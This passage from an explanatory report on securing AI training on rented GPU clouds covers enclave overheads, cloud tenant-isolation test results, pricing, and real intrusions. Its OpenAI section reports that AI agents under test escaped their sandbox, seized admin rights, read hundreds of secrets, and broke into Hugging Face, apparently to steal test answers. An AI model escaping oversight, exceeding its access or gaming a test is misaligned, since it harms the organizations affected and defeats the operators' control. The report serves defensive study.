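The last column uses a figure that Chrapek and colleagues cite from an earlier study. That study found that data moved between rented confidential machines with one GPU each at no more than 3 GB per second, compared with 40 GB per second between unprotected ones.

The slowdown depends on how much of the transfer can happen during calculation. Suppose each step of the example job requires 10 seconds of calculation. At 10 GB per second, the detour adds no time if the transfers overlap perfectly with the calculation, because they take only 6.6 seconds. If nothing overlaps, the step takes 16.6 seconds instead of the 11.3 it would take without the detour, an increase of almost half. At 3 GB per second, the transfers take longer than the calculation, so even with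 perfect overlap the job would run at less than half its normal speed. A tenant can raise the ratio of calculation to transfer by processing more examples per step, which lengthens the calculation without necessarily increasing the traffic.

These are estimates, and the real result could be worse. About one CPU core at a time handles encryption for each GPU, so sending and receiving at once may compete for it. They also leave out the time needed to encrypt network traffic. Chrapek and colleagues cite an overhead of up to 90% for IPsec, a common standard for network encryption. A tenant considering enclaves for a large job should therefore test at least two machines together before committing to 64.

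### TDISP and Vera Rubin

The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) is a standard for connecting a device such as a GPU or network card directly to a confidential virtual machine. It could remove the need to exchange encrypted copies through shared memory, because the virtual machine could accept a device as trusted and let it read and write private memory. Hardware at each end of the PCIe connection, rather than the CPU, would encrypt the traffic.

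If the GPU and network card both supported TDISP, they could exchange data directly again without exposing it to the host. The processor, firmware and operating system would also have to support TDISP. Confidential AI said in June 2026 that the necessary hardware and driver support was not yet available for its system, and Verma and Drean said the Linux kernel still needed to support TDISP.

TDISP would also add the network card to the trusted computing base, so a flaw in the card's firmware could expose the weights. Because TDISP protects only the connection inside the machine, the tenant would still have to encrypt data before sending it over the shared network.

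NVIDIA's newest systems instead enlarge the area that NVLink covers. VentureBeat reported in January 2026 that the Vera Rubin NVL72 encrypts every connection among the 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in a rack. NVIDIA describes the whole rack as a single security domain, compared with a maximum of eight GPUs on its B200 and B300 servers. NVIDIA says the systems are now in full production.

This could help the example job a great deal. Each copy of its model is spread over 64 GPUs, which would fit in one rack, so the 66 GB per GPU would stay on encrypted NVLink. Only the exchange between the eight copies would cross the network. Each GPU would hold one sixty-fourth of the gradients, or about 3.1 GB, and would send about 5.5 GB in a ring all-reduce across eight racks. Even with the detour at 10 GB per second, that would take just over half a second.

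NVIDIA promises "near-native performance" for Vera Rubin but gives no training measurements. In its description, the company also does not mention TDISP or say whether network cards can reach GPU memory directly in confidential mode. A tenant whose model needs more than one rack should find out whether they can before renting.

On October 21, 2026, NVIDIA launched Confidential Bare Metal, which provides enclaves to leading AI developers that rent dedicated servers from other companies, according to the Chinese news report *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (Sina, 2026). It could suit the example job better than a confidential virtual machine, but the tenant would also have to measure its effect on training speed.

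## Security tests of GPU clouds in operation

Careless configuration can expose a customer even when the hardware has no flaw. From April to July 2026, Nanos and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, a research firm that rates GPU clouds, tested 32 clusters from 25 providers. On some clusters, one customer could see information about other customers' systems, and on one, the testers showed that a customer could run code in another customer's environment.

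### How the tests worked

The testers evaluated clusters that providers gave them, using a customer's ordinary access. They also interviewed providers and customers about things a customer cannot easily check, such as how a provider manages firmware.

An automated audit, which took a few minutes, compared the installed software with the oldest versions free of known flaws. The testers also looked for configuration errors, such as a network that let them see other customers' machines. They sometimes built a demonstration to prove to the provider that a weakness was real. They invented no new attacks, and some of the flaws they found had been public for more than three years. The tests therefore show what a competent attacker could do with public information and AI coding tools, but provide little evidence about unpublished flaws.

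Nanos and colleagues told every provider what they had found, how to reproduce it and how to confirm a fix. They set a 90-day deadline, which no provider missed. When a provider responded slowly or with hostility, the researchers also told its current and prospective customers and investors.

### Networks that showed other customers' machines

On one InfiniBand network, the provider had given the testers a private partition but left the default partition active. A standard diagnostic tool listed 532 endpoints, whose names revealed other customers and internal parts of the network. The testers stopped there and told the provider to delete the default partition key and change the key that protects the network's directory.

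An endpoint is usually one network port, so the 532 endpoints would represent about 66 servers if they all belonged to GPU servers with eight ports each. A tenant can check its own list of endpoints the same way. The 64 machines in the example job have 512 InfiniBand ports, so a list with many more entries, not counting switches, probably includes other customers.

This case probably predates the 2026 tests. The provider's test finished in November 2025, and the provider said its engineers had fixed the keys by the end of that year. In April 2026, its marketing team twice asked SemiAnalysis to remove or rephrase a sentence about the visible endpoints, but SemiAnalysis kept it. In its ratings update that month, SemiAnalysis names two providers with this type of fault, FPT Smart Cloud of Vietnam and Ori, both of which it had tested in late 2025.

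On another cluster, the testers' four machines could not reach one another over InfiniBand but could discover 80 machines on the network. The provider had put the four machines in both a private partition and the default one, and had not set a management key. The provider said it had rushed to hand over the cluster before completing its normal setup. Its regular customers may therefore get better protection, although a provider might also rush when a paying customer urgently wants GPUs.

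Nanos and colleagues do not report reading any customer's data through these two networks. The exposure is still serious for a training job, because PyTorch's distributed functions rely on the network to keep out unauthorized users.

The testers also saw information about other tenants through server management controllers that providers had left open, Ethernet networks that did not separate tenants, and storage servers that did not properly enforce permissions.

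### A monitoring key that could read every tenant's data

One provider gave its customers monitoring dashboards built with Grafana, a program for displaying measurements. The testers had four machines, but their dashboard also showed someone else's. They reported this, investigated further, and found that the dashboard used a key that could read every customer's logs and metrics. The system separated customers' data only in the display, so anyone who used the key directly could read all of it.

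The key exposed how busy each GPU was, how much storage each directory used, the names of Slurm projects, and measurements from firewalls and switches. It also exposed the customers of companies that resold the provider's GPUs. The tenants included banks, telecommunications companies, AI research institutions and a national intelligence agency. The provider corrected the problem within a week, and the testers verified the fix.

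Metrics can reveal details of a training job even though they do not contain the model's weights. If a neighboring tenant saw the example job's checkpoint directory grow by 1.3 TB every few hours, they could guess that the model has about 100 billion weights, because Lablup's cluster saved about 13 bytes per weight. The GPU measurements would also show when the job starts, stalls and finishes.

### Old software, reused machines and exposed network cards

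Only a few of the neoclouds in the 2026 tests had an automated system for tracking security bulletins. Most of the others updated their software on a fixed schedule, monthly or less often. Under a monthly schedule, a flaw published the day after an update could stay unpatched for almost a month, even if a fix was available immediately.

In one comparison, an unnamed low-rated provider failed all four version checks because its CUDA, container software and network card firmware were out of date. Microsoft's Azure passed all four but failed a separate check because its NVIDIA driver was older than the required minimum, so a high rating does not guarantee that every component is current.

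One provider moved machines between tenants without reinstalling them. The testers do not report finding any malicious software left by an earlier customer.

The testers also checked whether a customer could reach the programmable network card from the server that the card was supposed to restrict. They had checked only a handful of providers this way, and found at least one server where the private link to the card was open. A customer with administrator rights on that server might have been able to change the firewall rules or leave altered software on the card for the next customer.

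### How several mistakes let one tenant run code in another

The most serious case involved a provider that used vCluster, open-source software that gives each tenant a separate Kubernetes control plane. Separate control planes let tenants manage their own containers, but they do not put those containers on separate machines. vCluster's Private Nodes option does, but this provider used Shared Nodes, so containers from different tenants could run on the same server.

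The testers first noticed that they could see the names of other tenants' projects and details of the physical servers. They then found three more problems:

- The software on the cluster was more than two years out of date.
- The provider had not correctly enforced the network rule that blocks connections by default.
- The kubelet, the program that starts and manages containers on each machine, was reachable from the public internet.

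Together, these mistakes gave attackers three possible ways to steal another tenant's credentials and run code in its environment. The testers built a working demonstration of one in an afternoon. They asked the provider for a second tenant account and used it as the victim to avoid attacking a real customer.

One of the real neighbors was a company that ran AI models for the public. An attacker could have read its users' prompts and possibly changed the answers. Changing them would be especially dangerous for users of coding agents that run commands without approval, because the attacker could insert a malicious command into a response. An attacker could therefore have used a weakness in one rented cluster to reach the computers of people who weren't the provider's customers.

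The provider fixed the problem after several reminders over a few months, mainly by upgrading vCluster and following its recommendations. The company behind vCluster says in *For AI Clouds, Hard Tenant Isolation Is Not Optional. SemiAnalysis Agrees* (2026) that the provider had ignored the software's documentation, and that the company helped it move to a safer design before SemiAnalysis published the case.

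vCluster has an obvious interest in blaming the configuration, but the testers reached the same conclusion. The age of the software may also help to explain the choice. Private Nodes became generally available only in August 2025. If the provider's copy of vCluster was as old as the rest of its software, it did not include the option that the company now recommends.

The case also shows the weakness of choosing security products by name. According to another vCluster page, SemiAnalysis's own rating criteria include "vCluster or similar isolation beyond container-based only." This provider could have truthfully said it used vCluster. A tenant would have learned more by asking whether two customers' containers ever run on the same machine.

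### When a container failed inside a virtual machine

A flaw in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit let a specially prepared container image run code as the host's administrator. The toolkit uses a helper program with administrator rights to connect containers to a server's GPUs, and the image could make that helper run the attacker's code.

The security company Wiz reported the flaw to NVIDIA in May 2025, and NVIDIA announced it in July as CVE-2025-23266, its number in the public catalog of software flaws. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* rates its severity at 9.0 out of 10. The flaw affected toolkit versions up to 1.17.7. Attackers could get in through any service that accepted customers' container images, without having to reach the server over the internet.

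Nanos and colleagues reported in November 2025 that SemiAnalysis had demonstrated the flaw on more than a dozen providers in its tests that year. Some clusters were still vulnerable during the 2026 tests, at least eight months after the fix became available. The testers used an image that only recorded whether its code had run outside the container. On several providers, the code had run outside the container with administrator rights.

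But those containers were running inside virtual machines. The escape gave the testers control of the virtual machine, not the physical server underneath, so it did not by itself give them access to customers in other virtual machines. The extra layer contained this particular flaw, but the testers did not go on to attack the virtual machine's boundary, so the tests do not show whether it would have withstood a further attack. Nanos and colleagues list breakouts from both virtual machines and containers among their overall results.

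The protection from the second layer also depends on which tenants share it. If only one tenant uses the virtual machine, an escape does not reach other tenants, but it exposes everything else that tenant keeps on the machine. In the example job, a malicious software package could use the flaw to get from one container to the credentials for the storage servers.

### Other tests of AI platforms

Wiz had used an earlier flaw in the same toolkit, CVE-2024-0132, to compare how well providers limited the damage from one failed container. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Ben-Sasson and Riancho, 2025) describes how the flaw let Wiz compromise more than ten cloud providers, with very different results.

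| Service | What the researchers could reach after escaping the container |
|---|---|
| Azure Container Instances | No other tenant's data |
| Replicate | Some shared data, but the attack triggered active detection |
| DigitalOcean's Paperspace | All tenants' models, secrets and source code |

The same flaw exposed far more of Paperspace's system than Replicate's, partly because of the credentials on each company's server. In *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage* (2025), the same researchers explain that the Replicate server held the password to a central database that passed requests to customers' models. An attacker might have been able to use it to read prompts and answers or interfere with them. The Paperspace server held powerful Kubernetes credentials, which the researchers used to list 727 machines and reach customers' secrets.

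NVIDIA's first fix for that flaw was incomplete, so providers that updated immediately were still vulnerable until they installed a second update. Wiz found that the flaw also affected gVisor, a sandbox that providers use to isolate containers more strongly. Wiz recommends at least one strong barrier, such as a virtual machine, in addition to the container. Wiz sells cloud security products, but the SemiAnalysis tests support its advice.

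In 2024, Wiz reported flaws in SAP AI Core that could have exposed other customers' data. According to SC Media's *SAP AI Core flaws show risks of training AI in shared environments*, it was the third AI service, after Hugging Face and Replicate, where Wiz had found poor separation between tenants. Wiz argued that AI services are particularly vulnerable because running a customer's model generally means running the customer's code. The companies have since changed their systems, so these findings don't show how secure those systems are now.

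Large cloud companies have had failures too. Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Vertex AI Workbench Cross-Tenant Full Account Takeover* (2026) describes a flaw in Google's service for running programming notebooks. In one mode, a notebook runs under a particular user's full identity, and the flaw let an attacker in another tenant steal that user's credentials with minimal interaction. The attacker would have gained much less if the notebook had used an identity with access to only one project.

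### What enclaves, access controls and logs would have done

The table applies the three defenses to the SemiAnalysis findings. The entries are inferences from how the defenses work, because the testers did not repeat the attacks with each defense in place.

| Finding | Would an enclave have helped? | Which access control would have prevented it? | What could a log have revealed? |
|---|---|---|---|
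| Visible InfiniBand endpoints | No, because the names are outside the enclave | Correct partitions and a protected directory | Unusual directory searches |
| Monitoring key for all tenants | Very little, because the metrics leave the enclave | A separate key for each tenant, checked by the database | One customer requesting another's data |
| Container escape | Yes, if each tenant has its own confidential virtual machine | A rule that accepts only approved images, until the provider updates the toolkit | Which account started the malicious image |
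| Code running in another tenant | Only if the victim has its own enclave and rejects unauthorized commands | Separate machines, blocked connections and a closed kubelet | Commands from an unexpected address |
| Machines reused without reinstallation | Attestation might expose altered software or firmware | A rule that keeps a machine out of service until the provider reinstalls it | A missing installation record |
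| Exposed network card | It would protect memory, but not the firewall rules on the card | A card setting that blocks access from the server | Changes to the card's software |

Enclaves would have helped least with the exposed networks and metrics, because the provider's shared services need this information to operate. Even a tenant using confidential virtual machines with perfect attestation could have revealed to other tenants when it was training and how much data it saved.

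Secure enclaves would have helped more if an attacker had escaped from a container onto a server that also held another tenant's data, because the attacker would then have had the powers of a malicious host. But an enclave that held both tenants' containers would not have protected against the escape.

Access controls could have prevented most of these failures, and most of the necessary controls already existed but were hard to apply consistently. One permissive setting could cancel a correct one, as with the default InfiniBand partitions. A tenant can look for such errors by renting a small second account and trying to reach its main cluster from there, which is the method SemiAnalysis used in the vCluster case. The tenant should first get the provider's permission.

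Reviewing the logs could have revealed several of the problems. On the monitoring system, however, the provider would need to know which customer had made each request. If all the dashboards used the same powerful key, a log that recorded only the key would not show who was looking at whose data. The detection at Replicate is encouraging because it happened after the container had already failed. Nanos and colleagues do not describe any provider noticing their tests before they reported the results.

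### How much the results can show

The 25 providers were not a random sample. They agreed to give clusters to a firm that would publish ratings, and providers with poor security had a reason to refuse. SemiAnalysis also sent the providers its criteria before the 2025 tests, and some rushed to patch serious flaws they had just learned about. Both effects would make the industry look safer than it is.

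Other factors, however, can make the problem look worse than it is. The cluster with 80 visible machines was unfinished, and an article about security failures concentrates on the worst results. SemiAnalysis also sells research on this market, so it benefits from attention to its ratings. The detailed descriptions and the providers' repairs make the individual findings credible, but they don't show that such failures are typical.

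Nanos and colleagues do not say how many clusters had each fault. The two badly configured InfiniBand networks they describe therefore do not show that two of the 32 clusters had this problem, especially as one case probably came from an earlier round. Some checks covered only part of the sample. Most of the providers with faults are unnamed, so a tenant cannot use the article to avoid them.

All the providers reported or demonstrated fixes, but the testers verified only some of them. Each check covered only one cluster at one time. A provider could reintroduce the same vulnerability when it adds machines or restores an old configuration, and new flaws will make today's software out of date.

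The tests also do not show how often attackers exploit these weaknesses. In MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025), the official record of the container toolkit flaw, the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists no exploitation as of July 18, 2025. That was three days after NVIDIA announced the flaw, so the assessment provides almost no information about the following year.

Better figures would require providers to disclose more. The Atlantic Council (2026), a US think tank, found that cloud companies do not comprehensively disclose flaws they can fix without customer action. It also found no system for tracking the same flaw across providers. A tenant therefore cannot tell whether a provider with no published failures has good security, has not looked for problems or has fixed them quietly.

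## Reports of real intrusions

In the four cases below, intruders got in through software that the victims had to keep reachable or had left open. None of the reports describes an attack on an enclave's hardware.

| Victim | Way in | What the intruder reached | Time until the victim noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June and July 2026 | An internal package server | Administrator control of a research cluster and 956 stored secrets | Nine days for the first takeover, despite an earlier alert; more than 11 days after the agents got back online |
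| Hugging Face, July 2026 | A malicious dataset | Several clusters and four private code repositories | About two days |
| NEAR AI, November 2026 | A flaw in software that runs models | Requests on one server, about 100 users' account details and 18 AI agents | Not disclosed |
| Users of Ray, 2024 and 2025 | A job interface open to the internet | Entire clusters, one with more than 1,000 machines | Unknown; the second campaign may have run for 14 months before researchers reported it |

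### OpenAI's research cluster

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could find and exploit software flaws. It had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The models, working as agents that could operate a computer for long periods without supervision, broke out of the test environment and took over parts of OpenAI's research systems. They also broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face, apparently to steal the test's answers.

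Code inside a research job gained administrator rights on the machine running it, and the damage then depended on what that machine could reach. Although the intruder was unusual, its position was close to that of an attacker on one of the tenant's 64 machines.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the test machines had no direct internet access, and the network rules blocked an agent that tried to connect on July 9. But the machines needed software packages, so OpenAI let them use an internal server that fetched packages from the internet. The agents exploited previously unknown flaws in this server to reach the internet.

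OpenAI had several chances to stop them:

- **May 26:** Agents in training runs reached the internet through the package server. An internal team noticed some disallowed internet access around this time.
- **June 27:** A monitoring tool raised an alert, one day after agents had gained administrator rights on the package server. Staff traced the activity to a test but advised that they did not need to stop it.
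- **July 5:** The agents' heavy use had crashed the server the night before. Responders now recognized the takeover, rebuilt the server and removed a credential that many jobs had shared.
- **July 7:** OpenAI restarted the tests. Just after midnight UTC, agents were back on the internet.
- **July 19:** Another alert led OpenAI to stop the tests for good.

Even on July 19, responders began stopping the tests five and a half hours after the alert. In that time, the agents read 956 secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring tool, and gained administrator rights on the machine running one of the containers. OpenAI has since set a goal of notifying staff of suspicious model behavior within 30 minutes. If staff cannot rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity. Had staff met these limits on July 19, they would have stopped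 the tests by about 13:00 UTC, before the agents read the secrets at 14:43.

OpenAI says its current monitoring, which reads the models' reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. This is plausible, but OpenAI made the assessment after it knew what to look for. An alert also might not have prevented the break-in, since staff investigated the June 27 alert and let the test continue.

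The July 19 activity also shows why a tenant has to replace signing keys as well as passwords. On July 13, agents stole the key that the package server used to sign administrator credentials. Agents in a separate test found a copy six days later, and it still worked. Anyone with the key could create new credentials, so deleting the existing administrator accounts would not have kept them out. Replacing the key on a fixed schedule would have limited use of the stolen key, even though nobody had noticed the theft.

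The agents also replaced a trusted container image on the package server with their own version. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine ran it. In a training job, all 64 machines may start from the same image, so a similar replacement could compromise them all at the next restart. A rule that accepts only images signed by the tenant would block this unless the attacker also had the signing key.

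OpenAI says the intrusion did not affect customer data or its products. It removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created, rebuilt the compromised cluster and stopped these jobs from using the package server. It reported shutting down all jobs using the main model's family by July 23, but then found another checkpoint from that family in use and shut it down on July 29. A tenant who has to withdraw a model quickly therefore needs a current list of where each checkpoint is running.

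### Hugging Face's production systems

Hugging Face automatically processes the datasets its users upload. On July 10, an agent found 14 working user credentials in a public dataset. The next day, an agent uploaded a malicious dataset. Flaws in the processing software exposed the credentials on a Hugging Face machine and later let agents run commands there. A training cluster that loads outside datasets has a similar weak point.

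The agents gained administrative access across several clusters within 13 hours of first running commands on one worker. They eventually ran code on 41 workers.

Two stolen credentials show how much a credential's permissions matter. One belonged to a machine and could read information only about that machine and the container on it. Kubernetes blocked an agent's attempt to use it to read other secrets. The other belonged to the data-processing service and could read a secret for the tool that Hugging Face used to manage its clusters. It gave the agents a route to about 54 destinations.

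The agents also reached a store that held 136 keys, according to Tailscale, which makes the private network software that Hugging Face used. The agents used one of these, a reusable key for adding machines to the network, to enroll 181 machines, whereas a single-use key would have admitted only one. Tailscale recommends short-lived credentials, or a separate service that adds a credential to each request without revealing it to the machine making the request. Tailscale sells such products, but tenants can do the same with other software.

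Nanos and colleagues point out that Hugging Face also lacked an admission rule against privileged containers. OpenAI confirms in its report that agents created a privileged container, with access to the host's files, in a connected cluster. Hugging Face says in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it has since introduced stricter admission controls, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials.

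Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses a language model to separate serious security signals from routine ones, detected the intrusion by connecting several signals. The company does not say exactly when. The agents first extracted data early on Saturday, July 11, and their last known action was on the afternoon of Monday, July 13, about 58 hours later. Hugging Face then changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend may have delayed its response.

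### What the Hugging Face logs established

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* replays 17,613 recorded actions. Many of the details came from the intruder's logs. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company as saying it retrieved some of these logs from an outside machine that the agents had used as a base. Investigators then compared them with records from Hugging Face's data-processing machines and other systems.

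Hugging Face concluded from this comparison that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, all apparently related to the test, and some technical records of searches. It found no changes to public models or datasets. A tenant cannot count on finding an intruder's notes, so it needs to keep enough independent records.

Hugging Face first tried to analyze the logs with commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own machines, and finished the analysis in hours. It says this work would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving its systems. Other companies can prepare by choosing and testing a local model before they need one.

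Replacing credentials also helped to identify the intruder. On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response, and both companies had found the same outside account in their investigations, so they realized they were probably dealing with the same incident.

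Two secondary timelines, one by Nanos and colleagues and the other by Willison (2026), get some of the dates wrong. Willison based the timeline in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* on a talk by OpenAI.

| Event | Secondary timeline | Companies' own reports |
|---|---|---|
| Agents first extract data from Hugging Face's production systems | July 9 (Nanos and colleagues) | July 11 |
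| Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | July 15 (Nanos and colleagues) | July 16 |
| OpenAI first contacts Hugging Face about it | July 16 (Willison) | July 17 |
| Agents get from a container to the machine beneath it in OpenAI's research cluster | Possibly July 8 (Nanos and colleagues) | July 19 |

The first difference matters most because counting from July 9 makes Hugging Face's response look about two days slower than it was. The confusion probably arose because Hugging Face's record also begins on July 9, when the agents were still working from another company's systems.

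### NEAR AI's confidential inference service

NEAR AI runs models for customers and uses enclaves to keep their requests private. Its *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes an intruder who got inside an enclave by exploiting a flaw in SGLang, the open-source program that ran the models. The intruder could run code on one server and, on November 8, could have observed requests being processed there, including those in confidential mode.

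Memory encryption did not help because the intruder's code was running inside the enclave, where each request must be decrypted before the model can answer it.

NEAR AI publishes its code so that customers can verify which software is running, but attestation might not have revealed the problem, because the approved version was vulnerable. Now that a fix exists, customers can reject servers that still report the old version.

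A sandbox inside the enclave might have stopped the intruder from sending the requests elsewhere, but it could not have hidden them from SGLang, which needed to read them.

The intruder also used the server to reach other parts of NEAR AI's infrastructure. The account details were held in an internal system behind a discontinued chat product. The intruder took chat histories, settings and logs from an older deployment of 18 AI agents outside any enclave. Two customers' access keys had also been exposed in logs. Stricter network rules and the removal of old systems could have limited this part of the damage, regardless of what happened inside the enclave.

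NEAR AI revoked all active sessions and administrator credentials, replaced the agents' access tokens and updated SGLang on every server. It published its report on November 9, one day after the exposure, but did not say when the intruder first got in, how the company noticed or which logs it used. It found no sign that the intruder had read stored conversations from the chat product.

This was a service answering requests, not a training cluster, and such a service has to accept input from many customers, any of whom might send something malicious. The example training job takes no requests from the public, so an outsider would more likely need a malicious package or dataset, or a stolen credential. An attacker who got in could find more of value, because a training machine handles unreleased weights and the credentials to read the training data, while NEAR AI's service runs models whose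 weights are already public.

### Campaigns against exposed Ray clusters

The Ray campaigns are closer to the example job because they targeted software that schedules AI work. Ray is an open-source program that distributes training and other tasks across many machines. Anyone who can connect to its job interface can submit a program without a password. Ray's developers dispute that this is a flaw and have not issued a patch, because they say Ray belongs only on a tightly controlled network.

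Many users nevertheless leave the interface open to the internet. In 2024, Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised* reported the first known campaign to exploit this. In November 2025, *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) reported a second campaign by different attackers. By then, more than 230,000 Ray servers were reachable from the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first report.

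That figure is the number of exposed servers, not break-ins, and it includes some honeypots, which are decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. Lumelsky and Elbaz do not say how many servers were compromised in the second campaign. They work for Oligo, which sells software to detect such attacks.

One compromised cluster had more than 1,000 machines and would have cost over $3 million a year to rent. The attackers mainly used the clusters to mine cryptocurrency, but they also stole database passwords. On one server, they could reach a shared storage drive with 240 GB of compressed source code, models and datasets. The report does not say whether they copied it. At an egress limit of 100 megabits per second, copying it would have taken at least 5.3 hours.

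Ray's job history recorded many of the attackers' commands, which helped the researchers reconstruct the campaign. But the attackers could also read the history, and they used its error messages to fix programs that had failed because of missing permissions. Job logs therefore need their own access controls.

Ray's measurements were less reliable than its job history. On one cluster, its dashboard showed 0% GPU use while 23.9 GB of GPU memory was occupied, a sign of hidden mining. Tenants can catch such discrepancies by comparing the scheduler's figures with measurements taken directly from the GPUs.

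The most important missing controls were a network rule to block outside connections and a login requirement for the job interface, both simple measures. An enclave would have offered little protection against an attacker who could submit jobs. If the example job used an exposed Ray interface, an attacker could start with access to all 64 machines instead of having to spread from one.

GitLab and GitHub, two websites for sharing code, removed accounts that the attackers were using to distribute their software. After GitHub did so on November 17, the attackers opened a new account within two hours. Closing an exposed interface would protect a cluster more reliably than relying on other companies to remove the attackers' accounts.

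### Why these reports cannot show how common intrusions are

Companies decide what to disclose and when. On July 24, Fortune (2026) reported that neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face had given the exact date of the attack. Hugging Face published a detailed account on July 27. On July 29, Fortune noted that OpenAI had added only a seven-point update to its original post.

The original post, OpenAI (2026), said OpenAI's security team had discovered the activity internally. This was true, but the post omitted that staff had investigated an alert in June and let the test continue, which OpenAI disclosed in its later technical report. An outsider who read only the first post would have learned much less about why the defenses failed.

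A company's own account of an intrusion can also serve its interests. SANS's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, written while OpenAI was still investigating, warns that a story about a dangerously capable model also serves as marketing. Hugging Face investigated separately, which makes the central facts more credible, though OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's report. NEAR AI's account has no comparable outside confirmation.

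Intrusions that cause obvious trouble are more likely to be discovered. OpenAI's agents crashed a server, and the Ray attackers consumed large amounts of computing power. Someone who used a valid credential to copy a checkpoint once might cause neither problem, and if nobody noticed, there would be no report. None of these accounts describes a theft of unreleased weights, but that is weak evidence that such thefts are rare.

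Calculating an intrusion rate would require the number of intrusions and the number of clusters at risk over the same period. The Ray reports come closest, but they count compromised servers in 2024 and exposed servers in 2025, so dividing one by the other would not give the chance that an exposed server was attacked, let alone the risk to a well-protected training cluster.

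## Surveys, prices and documentation on the cost of operation

A tenant can estimate what the defenses would cost, but cannot tell from incident reports how likely an attack is. Enclaves usually add only a small surcharge to the hourly price, but slower training and the staff needed to keep attestation working can cost much more.

### How many organizations say they use enclaves

*Unlocking the Future of Data Security* (Bues, 2025) reports a July 2025 survey by the market research firm IDC on confidential computing, the industry's term for running software in attested enclaves. IDC surveyed 600 managers and executives in seven countries, at organizations with 500 to 10,000 employees. All respondents worked at least weekly on specifying or developing systems for confidential or regulated data. IDC gave them a definition of confidential computing and asked which stage of adoption best described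 their organization.

| Stage | All (600) | Finance (100) | Healthcare (100) | Government (100) | Other (300) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In production | 18% | 37% | 29% | 21% | 8% |
| Piloting or testing | 57% | 58% | 64% | 73% | 48% |
| Planning to deploy within 24 months | 19% | 3% | 5% | 1% | 34% |
| No active plans | 6% | 2% | 2% | 5% | 10% |

The overall 18% depends heavily on who took part, because half the respondents came from three fields that handle a lot of sensitive data. If those fields had made up a tenth of the sample, the share in production would have been about 10%.

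The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, paid for the study. ABI Research lists Arm, Google, Intel and Microsoft among the group's leading members in 2022, and an NVIDIA employee chairs its technical council (Confidential Computing Consortium, 2026). These companies sell confidential computing technology and benefit if it looks popular. Bues says 75% of organizations are "already using" it, but about three-quarters of those were only piloting or testing it.

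Some respondents may also have been unsure what they were reporting. In France, 89% said their organization was using or testing confidential computing, but only 73% called themselves familiar or very familiar with the concept.

The figures are little guide to training, because a bank that keeps one payment service in a CPU enclave counts the same as a developer training on 512 GPUs. Only 36% of respondents called protecting AI training data a top priority. One prominent GPU deployment, the expansion of Apple's Private Cloud Compute described by Google Cloud, answers users' requests and does not train models.

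IDC also asked respondents what challenges or risks they saw in adopting the technology. The most common answer was validating attestation, named by 84.5%, and 74.7% named a lack of skilled staff. Only 21.3% named slower performance, which suggests that few were thinking of training on many GPUs, where the measured slowdowns are substantial.

### What the major clouds charge

Microsoft and Google sell confidential virtual machines with one NVIDIA H100 GPU. The table compares their on-demand hourly prices with those of similar ordinary machines.

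| Cloud and region | Ordinary | Confidential | Where the confidential version is available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure, East US 2 | $6.98 | $6.98 | 4 regions, compared with 28 for the ordinary version |
| Google Cloud, us-central1 | $10.92 | About $12.02 | 3 zones, in Iowa, Ohio and the Netherlands |

The Azure prices come from two pages of the price tracker CloudPrice: *Standard_NCC40ads_H100_v5* for the confidential machine in November 2026 and *Standard_NC40ads_H100_v5* for the ordinary one in December. The confidential machine costs more in some other regions, such as Central US, where it is $7.89.

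Holori's *GCP a3-highgpu-1g Price* gives Google's ordinary price as of April 2026. In June, Google Cloud's *Confidential VM pricing* listed a surcharge of $0.98 per hour for the GPU, plus small amounts for processors and memory. The total surcharge for this machine is about $1.10 per hour, or 10% of the ordinary price. Google Cloud's *From clicks to clusters* names the three zones.

Neither product suits the example job, which needs machines with eight GPUs. Microsoft's *NCCads H100 v5 series* lists a maximum network speed of 40 gigabits per second (5 GB per second) for the Azure machine. With one GPU per machine, each GPU would have to fetch nearly all of the model's 200 GB of weights over the network twice per step, and exchange a similar amount of gradients. Transferring this data, about 590 GB in total, would take almost two minutes, compared with the 10 seconds of calculation assumed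 earlier. The confidential machine costs no more per hour, but it would do very little training in that time.

Amazon's cloud, AWS, has no separate price for confidential computing to compare. AWS describes its protection as "always on" in every machine built on its Nitro hardware, which it says gives its staff no way to access customers' instances. In September 2025, AWS added attestation for these machines, including those with GPUs (AWS, 2025). Tenants can now check the software, but they still have to trust Amazon's account of its own hardware.

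According to elsiejang1, in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, Google's AI chips, called TPUs, do not yet support a confidential mode. A developer that trains on several kinds of chip may therefore be able to protect only part of its work with such a mode.

### Keeping attestation working

The tenant has to maintain a list of approved measurements, which are the software hashes and firmware versions that its verifier accepts. A new driver or firmware version can change these measurements. NVIDIA pairs each release with particular versions, such as CUDA 13.0 with driver 580.65.06, so staff often have to update and test several components together. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* assigns the compatibility checks to three administrators, who cover the hardware, the host's operating system and Kubernetes.

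A cautious update has four steps:

1. Staff install the new software on a spare machine, test it and record its measurements.
2. They add the new measurements to the approved list without removing the old ones.
3. They restart the training machines with the new software, usually at a checkpoint.
4. They remove the old measurements.

Staff should take the last step only after every machine has restarted, but they must not skip it, because skipping it would let a malicious host return to a version with a known flaw. ANSSI calls checking versions and security options tedious and error-prone, although third-party software libraries can do some of the checking.

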